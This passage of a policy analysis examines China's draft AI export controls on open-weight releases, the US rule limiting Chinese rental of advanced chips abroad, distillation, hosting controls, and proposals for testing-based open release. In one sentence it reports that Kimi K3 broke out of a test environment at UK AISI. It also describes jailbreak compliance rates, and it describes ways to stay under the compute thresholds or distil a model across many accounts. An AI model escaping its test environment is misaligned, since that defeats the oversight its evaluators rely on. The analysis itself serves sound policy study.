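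Under a broader reading, a general model that was good enough at hacking could count as prohibited. The automatic licences that the ministry describes apply only to restricted technologies, so the model's developer would have no licence to apply for and could not lawfully publish it abroad.

The draft excludes technology in the public domain, and Akin reads that exclusion as covering every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. On that reading, the ban can only work before a tool is first published, and the draft would probably not control the copies of ARTEX that were already circulating online.

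### Does a first publication need a licence?

The Commerce Ministry explained its treatment of open release in a Q&A, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The controls would not cover AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. The ministry also lists open-sourcing among the kinds of export that would qualify for automatic licences and similar measures. These exports could "proceed upon registration", according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, meaning more or less as soon as the company reported them.

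Automatic licences for open-sourcing would be unnecessary if publishing a model were enough to take it outside the controls. The most natural reading, then, is that the first publication of a restricted model is an export and needs a licence, while later downloads of the same weights do not. Under American law, posting the weights very probably does take them outside the controls. BIS would have to change its rules before it could stop an open release, whereas Chinese officials might only have to withhold a licence.

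The ministry has not explained whether officials could refuse an application, which is its most important omission. "Automatic" suggests that they would approve every one, but the ministry has not published the procedure, the conditions or any grounds for refusal. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the promised measures as exemptions already in force.

The ordinary licensing procedure would suit open release badly, because a developer that posts weights online has no single customer and signs no contract. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, an exporter first needs approval to begin serious negotiations with a foreign customer, which can take 30 business days. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which can take another 15. ChinaTalk notes that the temporary registration form has a field for exports made without a contract, which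 it thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

The meaning of "open-sourcing" is also uncertain. The ministry presumably means to include open-weight models, since a strict definition would exclude most of the releases it says it wants to encourage. But publishing the weights would exempt only what the developer had published, so private training code would still be subject to export controls.

It is also unclear whether developers must already register an open release, because the announcement doesn't list publication among the triggers for registration. The closest trigger is licensing a technology for use abroad, which an open licence arguably does. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the steps for open-sourcing their models and authorising foreign use. If the report is right, officials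 already expect at least some developers to register before an open release.

The report is weak evidence, though. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that the report identified no model versions, destination countries or individual authorisations. According to ChinaTalk, no DeepSeek model had reached 2 trillion parameters, so the company may have registered because of a high ranking or to be safe. Registration gives the ministry information about an export and is not a licence, although the Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls the outcome an approval.

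### The draft applied to four situations

The table assumes that the ministries adopt the draft unchanged and keep their promises about automatic licences. Hazel is an invented model with 300 billion parameters that is in the top ten of a global usage ranking.

| Situation | Registration since October 2026 | Licence under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already public, such as Kimi K3's | No | No |
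| First open release of a 3-trillion-parameter model | Probably | Automatic, unless it counts as a prohibited cyber tool |
| First open release of Hazel | Probably | Automatic |
| Hosted service for foreign users, run from China | Apparently not | No |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need a licence under the draft controls if Moonshot were publishing it for the first time. Its weights have been online since July, so foreign companies could keep downloading and running them. But they could not count on getting anything Moonshot has not released, such as a checkpoint that would help them continue training the model.

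The new 3-trillion-parameter model has a real counterpart in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 24 October and places in that size class. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Under the draft, a model that large would be controlled for its size alone. Because the list was not yet in force, Moonshot probably only had to register.

The draft covers Hazel only because of its ranking, and the type of licence its developer needs depends on how the model is released. Publishing the weights for everyone would need only an automatic licence. Giving a hospital in Jakarta a private copy of an unpublished version would seem to need an ordinary licence. The AI Diffusion Rule had the same odd result of treating private sharing more strictly than publication. Officials could take 45 business days, or nine weeks, over the two steps of the ordinary licence, not counting the negotiations.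 If Hazel fell out of the top ten in that time, the developer would no longer need the licence.

The draft does not restrict hosted access, so foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets software send requests to the model). They could also use that access for distillation, which means training another model on the restricted model's outputs. The draft is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which targeted hosted access to Anthropic's models.

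The ministry also counts deploying a restricted model abroad as an export, even if the developer keeps control of it. TecAdmin lists Alibaba's prices for Qwen4-Max in Singapore and Virginia. If Alibaba runs the model in data centres there, it has sent the weights abroad, although no customer can download them. The ministry says a company's own cloud abroad could qualify for an automatic licence. An Amazon server might not qualify, which could be a problem for developers such as Z.ai that sell through American cloud companies. The controls do not cover small versions that run on a phone or laptop, but the ministry has not said how small they must be.

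### What developers did in October and November

On 16 November, a month after the announcement, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. This was a change from earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba promised to publish smaller models in the series soon. Whether Alibaba publishes its weights matters to foreign users because Qwen has been the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world.

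Moonshot and Tencent kept publishing weights but reduced their models' ability to attack computers. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the text and practice tasks it used to train K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%.

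This reduction is modest, since K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, and publishing it would give the public more hacking ability than K3 did. Nobody has independently verified the scores, and Moonshot deliberately kept the model's general coding skills, which are much of what an attacker needs. A hostile user could also try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called this kind of filtering a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

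Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk standard whose baseline includes the best closed models, so Moonshot could publish a model far better at hacking than any other open model, as long as some closed model was better still.

Bloomberg's reporters Ding and Anderson connect these changes to the export proposal, which came a few weeks earlier. The timing suggests a link, but it also makes the draft less likely to be the main cause of Moonshot's change. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days after the ministries published the draft, too little time to filter the training data for a model this size and then train it, so it must have decided to filter the data earlier. It could have known what was coming, because the ministry says it consulted leading companies beforehand, and the state-affiliated account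 dates work on the revisions to the first half of the year. No public evidence shows what Moonshot knew.

Developers had other reasons to worry about hacking. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at UK AISI, and CrowdStrike had reported on the Vapor Panda campaign in October. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models would soon be able to do real harm. In early November China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing it in August, two months before the draft.

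The link to the draft is weaker still for Alibaba. The promised automatic licence would have let it publish Qwen4-Max, and ChinaTalk had pointed out that developers had a reason to release large models quickly, before the list became final. Alibaba instead kept the model's weights closed. It may have wanted to avoid trouble while the rules were unsettled, or it may have decided to stop giving away its best product. Bloomberg's report on the launch, published in The Straits Times as *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, mentions stronger security measures after worries about open-weight models but does not connect the decision to the export proposal.

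Open release continued for smaller models. The speech technology company iFlytek published a model with 293 billion parameters on 22 October, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). In late November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported on an open-weight model from China Telecom with 285 billion parameters. Both models are about a seventh of the size that would require a licence, so they show that the announcement did not deter developers from open release in general, but they are weak evidence of what will happen to the largest models.

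### Protecting an asset or preparing to close the supply

The Commerce Ministry presents the draft as a routine update that targets no country and keeps dangerous technology away from terrorists and criminals. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* say that China also now has valuable technology of its own to protect. ChinaTalk cites a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping treated the protection of intellectual property as part of national security, so the aims of improving security and protecting Chinese technology are hard to separate.

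Much of the draft fits this account. It covers training code and checkpoints, which even open developers usually keep secret. The temporary registration duty also applies when a foreign company takes control of Chinese technology. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and Beijing forced the companies to undo the deal. Under the draft rules, a similar sale would need a licence even if the company had moved abroad first.

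Protecting intellectual property is a weaker reason to control a model's weights when its developer wants to give them away. Automatic licences would also do little for security, because anyone, including the groups that worry the ministry, could still get a world-leading model. Unless officials can refuse some applications, the licence would mainly give them a record of each release.

This is why some observers think Beijing is preparing to restrict open models later. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries, such as rare earth processing. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, welcomes the draft partly because it gives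 China a counterweight to American chip controls. The ministry has also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which suggests it may use access to technology to reward partners.

Export controls would give Beijing only limited leverage over open models, because it could hold back only future models and would have to hold them back from friendly countries too. Withholding them would still hurt companies that depend on regular updates, including Indian businesses, which *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes as facing uncertainty over future releases. Chinese developers would also lose the foreign users they have won by publishing their models, which gives Beijing a strong reason not to withhold models lightly.

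The available evidence suggests that the immediate aim is to protect open release. The ministry included it in its list of favoured exports, and state media reassured developers within a week. But the same rule could also be used to restrict open release. If a first publication needs a licence, officials could later block a particular model by no longer granting its licence automatically, without a new law. Foreign users will learn more from the final catalogue and its procedures, especially about whether officials can refuse to license an open release and on what grounds.

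## The November 2026 chip rule: acting before a model exists

Washington cannot withhold a publication licence from a Chinese developer, as Beijing could under its draft, but it can make the developer's next model harder to train. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a 132-page rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent outside China, and took effect three days later. Its stated aim is to undermine their ability to use advanced American chips to "train advanced SI models", as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports. (SI stands for super intelligence.)

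The rule treats developers that publish their weights the same as those that keep them private. It still matters for open release, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models.

### How Chinese companies came to rent American chips

Since October 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they are "for an entity" based in China. Chinese companies therefore could not buy the chips but seemed free to rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

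The industry had reason to think this was legal because BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military or weapons use. But it set no limit on how much computing such companies could rent.

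BIS now says the 2023 wording always covered some rentals. It considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them, even indirectly, or if it uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation should report themselves. The National Law Review mocks the idea that this prohibition has existed since 2023.

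### The new threshold

The main addition, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. TPP (total processing performance) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved. Restricted companies are those based in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Malaysian subsidiary also counts if its ultimate parent is in Beijing. BIS will consider applications case by case.

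News reports and law firms have translated the threshold into different numbers of chips. TechCrunch put it at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA, while the National Law Review calculates that 334 of the newer B200s would exceed it. Both are right, because the rule limits computing power rather than the number of chips:

- H100: 12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips
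- B200: 12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

The threshold covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads and operate as one, so a developer can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run between two buildings. It could still stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres and using them for separate jobs, such as small experiments or answering customers' requests.

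The table applies the new threshold and BIS's reading of the 2023 control to four invented cases. In each, an operator outside the United States is about to buy H100s and has agreed to rent some of them to one Chinese company.

| Data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half of the computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 800 | Yes (12.7 million) | No (8%) |
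| 500 chips | 300 | No (4.7 million) | Yes (60%) |
| 1,000 chips | 400 | No (6.3 million) | No (40%) |
| Two linked sites of 1,000 chips | 400 at each | Yes (12.7 million) | No (40%) |

Only the third operator could receive its chips without a licence under either control, unless it were in a country where BIS requires a licence for every shipment.

### How large a model the threshold allows

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. In practice, training uses only part of that speed. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would need the following time for a run of 10²⁵ operations:

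10²⁵ / (750 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 13 months.

This assumes the chips run without interruption and the training run succeeds on the first attempt. Newer chips would not shorten the run much, because the developer could rent fewer of them. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve its length, since the chips do twice as many operations a second at that precision for the same TPP.

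| Training run | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | About 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Largest Chinese runs, by Epoch AI's estimates | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 26 months |
| Threshold in China's draft controls | 10²⁶ | Nearly 11 years |

A Chinese developer could therefore train a model like gpt-oss on computing rented without a licence, but it would struggle to match the largest Chinese models this way. If open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, a model that took 13 months to train would probably be outdated when it was finished.

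The threshold is lower than the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, which let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. But BIS can grant licences above the threshold, and the rule's strictness depends largely on how often it does. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained which factors will decide an application.

### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller usually knows which data centre it is supplying but not who rents the chips. Under the rule, BIS therefore expects the seller to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

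The checks also have to cover indirect arrangements. A data centre might rent 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean start-up that is training a model for a company in Shanghai. According to Holland & Knight, the rule covers customers that train or help train models for restricted companies, or provide models to those companies.

That last phrase could cause trouble for open developers outside China. Suppose a French company trains a model on 1,000 H100s in Sweden and publishes the weights, and Chinese companies download them. On a literal reading, the French company has provided them with a model, so the chips might have needed a licence. BIS probably did not intend this, and it would be hard to show that the seller knew who would download the model. But if BIS did read it this way, its chip controls would restrict open release, even though the published weights themselves are very probably outside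 the EAR.

The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre in Thailand later takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country that needs its permission. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn recipients about this even when the original sale needs no licence. Data centres already providing restricted companies with computing above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

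BIS's authority to regulate these operators is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The bill has not become law. The requirement for sellers has a clearer legal basis, because shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export. Commerce's June order on Anthropic's models had no such basis for most users, who received only answers to their prompts.

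Another gap is that the new section covers only foreign data centres, so it does not limit what a Chinese company rents inside the United States. However, American authorities can investigate a provider in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia.

### Five countries and a tighter rule for foundries

BIS also wants to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips themselves through third countries. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has American headquarters and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Legal 500 calculates that about 45 countries are now subject to such a requirement, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more.

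A Chinese company might also design its own chip and have a foreign foundry make it. The rule makes it harder for a foundry to classify such a chip as uncontrolled, and requires a licence for certain advanced chips whose designer BIS has neither approved nor authorised. It also affects designers in other countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for unapproved Israeli designers, because they can't qualify as authorised.

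In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips sold directly to China. Chinese developers may therefore be able to buy some chips at home even as the November rule limits what they can rent abroad.

### Do controls work better before publication?

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". The most obvious candidate is the supply of chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which companies have to make, sell and ship, so officials can refuse a particular buyer. Controlling chips also avoids most of the First Amendment problems of requiring a licence to publish.

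In the same document, BIS tightened its controls on chips and rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which ended its control on closed weights. This makes some sense if the aim is to slow Chinese developers, who train their own models. It does less to prevent theft or private transfers of American weights, which was partly the purpose of the Diffusion Rule.

Smuggling is the most direct way around a chip control. The American prosecution that Gomes cites involved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. If each cost $30,000, that would be more than 5,000 chips, or about seven times the new threshold. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The new licences and customer checks should make smuggling harder, but only if BIS has enough staff to follow up suspicious orders.

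Some members of Congress want to go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) opposes the bill, calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". SIA's members would bear much of the cost, but the concern about reliability is reasonable because a flaw in the mechanism could affect every customer who relies on the chips.

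Chinese developers can also use Chinese chips. China Telecom trained its open-weight Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei chips, unwire.hk reported. That shows a developer can train a fairly large model without Nvidia's chips, but not whether Huawei can supply enough to replace all the chips Chinese companies now rent abroad. BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" the EAR, but it has little prospect of enforcing that inside China.

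Efficiency gains weaken the control more gradually. If better training methods halved the operations needed for a given ability, the 13-month run would take six and a half months on the same chips. DeepSeek trained R1 despite earlier chip restrictions, which is reason to take this effect seriously. But a developer with more chips can use the same methods to train a better model. Chip limits may therefore preserve a gap between developers for years without keeping any particular ability scarce for long.

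The control has almost no effect on models that developers have already released. Anyone can adapt Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's models with far less computing than it took to train them. OpenAI assumed that an attacker fine-tuning gpt-oss would have a budget of at least a million dollars. At $3 per chip-hour, a million dollars would rent 750 H100s for about 18 days. Attackers from a restricted country could do this without reaching the threshold, and the rule does not cover attackers from anywhere else.

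Khawam's argument is therefore strongest for future frontier models, whose developers need a lot of computing power at once. Even for those models, the November rule would probably only delay the point at which an open model matches the hacking abilities of today's best closed ones, which could give defenders more time to fix their software. It is too early to measure any such effect, because developers probably trained most of the models they will publish in early 2027 on chips they were using before the rule took effect.

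### Distillation as a way around the limits

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computing that someone else paid for, and it can take very little computing of its own. Suppose a company collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, and uses them to train a model with 300 billion parameters, all active for every token. At six operations per parameter per token, the training takes:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²¹ operations.

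At the rate assumed above, 750 H100s would finish in under four hours. Even 1,000 times as much data would take less than five months.

This comparison overstates the advantage of distillation, because it leaves out the training of the capable model that the company starts from. But the company can start from an open-weight model for free. The distilled model usually acquires only some of the original's abilities, most reliably those that the questions covered. A developer that wanted to overtake the frontier would still need its own research and a large supply of chips.

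Allegations of distillation, such as Anthropic's against DeepSeek, are hard for outsiders to check. A provider's records can show that a group of accounts sent vast numbers of systematic questions, but not what the people behind them did with the answers. Similar answers from the two models would be some evidence of distillation, but both might have learned from the same public text, which now includes a lot of AI output. Even if distillation were proven, it would be unclear how much it contributed to DeepSeek's progress.

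Providers can make distillation harder by limiting how much each account uses, verifying customers' identities, looking for coordinated questioning and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, which is useful training material. These measures also inconvenience legitimate customers who send many requests. A distiller can respond by spreading its questions over many accounts or buying access through a reseller.

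The law is less developed. Commerce's June order would have stopped foreign customers from distilling Fable 5, but only by stopping them from using it at all. The Remote Access Security Act, which deals with foreign access to controlled technology over a network, might give BIS a more targeted power. But it probably would not cover a hosted model, because the November rule removed the only control-list entry written for model weights.

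The November rule itself might restrict some access to hosted models. It covers computing that a customer uses to provide models to restricted companies, so it might apply to an American developer serving Chinese companies from a large data centre in Tokyo, though it would not apply to the same service run from Virginia. A limit of 12 million TPP is also poorly suited to catching a few thousand accounts that collect answers, because they would use only a small part of a data centre's capacity.

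### Hosting companies as a point of control

The largest open models are too big for most people to run at home. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips), although 20 with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the weights. The extra chips presumably provide working memory and let the model serve many users at a reasonable speed.

Most people who want to run K3 will therefore have to rent chips or use the model through a company that hosts it. This gives governments a possible point of control after the weights are published. A hosting company can monitor and block its users, as the provider of a closed model can. A company that only rents out chips has less control, because customers can install whatever they like, but it can check who they are and cut them off if it learns of an attack.

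The November rule was not designed to limit who can run K3. The recommended 64 accelerators, if they are H100s, amount to about 1 million TPP, or a twelfth of the threshold. A Chinese company could therefore run 11 copies of K3 at that size in a foreign data centre without reaching the threshold. A criminal group based in Germany or Nigeria could run any number of copies, because neither country is on the restricted list.

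A government could write a separate rule requiring hosting companies to identify everyone who rents 64 or more advanced chips. At $3 an hour each, 64 chips cost about $4,600 a day, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies as well as criminals. Identifying customers would be less intrusive than making them apply for licences, and it would help investigators trace an attack. But criminals could use front companies, or rent from a host in a country without such a rule. The checks would also need to protect customers' privacy, since one reason to run an open model is to avoid leaving records with a provider.

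Compression weakens this control because storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs. At 16 bits per parameter, K3's weights would take up 5.6 terabytes and need 70 chips just to hold them. The published files use about 4.5 bits per parameter on average, so Moonshot has already made most of the easy reductions. Going down to 2 bits per parameter would cut the minimum to nine chips, though the model would probably perform worse.

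Misuse of smaller models is harder to control through hosting companies, because an attacker can buy the hardware and run the model where no hosting company can see what they are doing. The larger gpt-oss model runs on one chip. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of China Telecom's 285-billion-parameter model would just fit on two. Distillation can transfer some of a large model's abilities to one of this size. Attackers may not need the largest models, since the Vapor Panda campaign succeeded with DeepSeek and mostly familiar methods.

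## Proposals that make open release depend on testing and timing

Under limits on chips and hosting, developers still decide whether to publish their models. Two proposals from autumn 2026 would attach conditions to that decision. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, wants American laboratories to publish models regularly, after independent tests, in return for protection from antitrust law. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, have written a procedure for developers to follow before and after an open release.

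Özcan and colleagues had already put forward the general idea in July 2025, when they proposed that developers open a model only if they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. They complained that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Neither of the newer proposals prevents this, because the Manhattan Institute would only reward companies for publishing tested models, and Concordia AI and Z.ai only offer them a method.

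### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, starts with the leading American laboratories' request to Congress for an antitrust safe harbour. This would protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so this cooperation is legally risky. If OpenAI told Anthropic which accounts it had caught distilling its models, and both companies then blocked those accounts, a blocked customer might sue them for acting together.

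Under the proposed trade, a laboratory that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations. It could keep its most advanced models closed.

The institute's main motive is competition with China. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. American companies publish models only occasionally, so a start-up can't plan its product around the next release. A schedule would make planning easier. It would also give hosting companies more American models to compete to offer, which would push the price of using them towards the cost of the computing.

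The institute also makes a security argument, citing CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used common jailbreaks, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Replacing Chinese models with American ones would help companies protect their customers more than it would hinder capable attackers, who could strip the refusals out of a published American model too.

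Congress would have to create the safe harbour, and each laboratory would choose whether to claim it. Outside evaluators would then test the laboratory's models, and the laboratory could publish only those that passed. It is harder to decide how a failed test should affect the laboratory's antitrust protection. If one failure ended the protection, laboratories would submit weak models that were sure to pass, but if the protection continued however many models failed, a laboratory could keep it without publishing anything. Congress might avoid both problems by requiring the laboratory to publish an older model that passes when a newer one fails.

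### How narrow the safe zone is

The institute accepts that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish, and pose no threat to the developer's intellectual property. These requirements are demanding, but it argues that a narrow range of models can meet all three.

The first two requirements conflict most directly over hacking, where UK AISI put open models four to seven months behind closed ones. If that lag held, an American laboratory that wanted to match the best open models in November 2026 would have had to publish a model about as good at hacking as the closed models of April to July. Those include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has never released to the public. A laboratory could try to remove the hacking skill first, but that is hard without making the model worse at programming.

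Open release makes intellectual property harder to protect, because a developer can block an account that is distilling a hosted model but can't stop anyone from studying published weights. The institute says fear of distillation is one reason the laboratories keep even their older models closed. It cites a claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but a laboratory that believes it will want a lot in return for publishing its weights.

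The outcome also depends on the evaluators' baseline. If they pass any model that is no more dangerous than the Chinese ones already online, the tests will rarely block a competitive release. If they set a fixed limit instead, American releases will stop once competitive models exceed it, while Chinese developers keep releasing theirs. The schedule would then fail when the institute most wants American models to be available.

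Somebody would also have to pay for the tests. CAISI is the obvious candidate to run them, but its budget is small. Laboratories could hire private evaluators, but those evaluators would have a financial reason to please the laboratories.

The antitrust protection creates a risk that companies meeting to discuss distillation will also discuss prices or launch dates. Regular open releases would partly offset this risk, but only if the published models are good enough that customers unhappy with the leading laboratories could switch to them.

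### A framework with stricter triggers for open weights

The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, has no legal force. It applies to open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach the frontier. It adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, which defines "red lines" as unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings that more safeguards are needed.

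To decide whether an open model has crossed a threshold, the developer considers four things together:

- *deployment environment*: where people will run the model, and under what oversight;
- *threat source*: who or what could cause harm with it;
- *enabling capability*: what a well-resourced user could get out of the weights after retraining them;
- *societal resilience*: how well society could withstand the harm and recover.

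A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and recommend a holistic judgement.

They say the trigger should be lower for open weights because publishing exposes a model to every kind of user at once. They distinguish ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to the model's developer.

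As a hypothetical example, a company might add safeguards to its hosted models once they score 60% on a hacking test. For an open model, it might lower that threshold to 45% and apply it to the model's score after the kind of adversarial fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. A model that scored 40% before this fine-tuning and 50% after it would need more caution as an open release, but not as a hosted product. Under the framework, the developer decides how much to lower the threshold.

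After testing, the developer puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously altered versions | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer only hosted access while testing continues |
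| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate the model again |

### Steps before and after publication

Tse and colleagues want developers to start taking precautions before training, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data and estimating how much more dangerous the finished model would be without its safeguards. According to research they cite, this gap grows with model size, so a developer planning a larger model should expect to rely more on its safeguards.

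Before release, the developer simulates how someone might tamper with the model and gives auditors full access to the weights. It also compares the model with existing tools to estimate the marginal risk. A model more capable than the best closed ones gets the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, while one well below them gets simpler checks. The developer should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods or the model's tools.

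After release, the developer can detect misuse only indirectly. It can look at how people abuse similar hosted models, check altered versions on public hosting sites, and embed a hidden signature in the weights so that investigators can recognise copies, though determined users can remove it. Hosting sites can check who their customers are. If the developer later decides that a published model belongs in the red zone, it can only ask others to prepare for the consequences.

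### Where the framework could break

The developer makes the final decision about release, largely on its own evidence, and has a commercial interest in the outcome. Tse and colleagues accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, depending partly on how much risk they tolerate. This is manageable with hosted models because each company controls its own service. But when the most permissive developer releases open weights, its model becomes available worldwide, even if ten stricter companies would have kept a similar one closed.

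A similar difficulty arises because the framework makes a model's acceptability depend on how resilient the receiving society is, but a developer that posts weights online sends them to every society at once. A model that well-defended banks in Shanghai could withstand might do great damage to a hospital system elsewhere. Developers who used the least prepared country as their standard might never publish a frontier model, while using their own country as the standard would impose the risk on others.

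A staged release in the yellow zone helps only if defenders use the delay and attackers have to wait longer than they otherwise would. Some attackers may have other ways to get the same ability.

### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a mathematical model of this problem. It compares four policies for an AI model that a laboratory has already built:

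1. *Controlled access*: people use the model through the developer's service or under special arrangements, and the weights stay private.
2. *A defender-first window*: selected defenders get the model first, and the developer publishes the weights later.
3. *Safeguarded open weights*: the developer publishes immediately, with refusals and other default protections in place.
4. *Minimally restricted open weights*: the developer publishes immediately, with few protections.

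Three groups respond differently when the developer withholds the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, such as stolen weights or a foreign model. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, can also look for substitutes but usually have less money and face more legal limits. Opportunistic attackers use what is easy to get and make little effort to find a substitute.

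Commey gives each group a substitution rate, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that it finds an adequate substitute. If the rate is constant, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute by time *t* is:

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

If the developer publishes immediately, everyone has access from the start, and the chance is 100%. The gain from release is the difference, multiplied by *q*, a measure of how useful the AI model is to that group. This is Proposition 2:

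gain = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. With *q* set to 1 for everyone, the results after one year are:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of access if withheld | Gain from immediate release |
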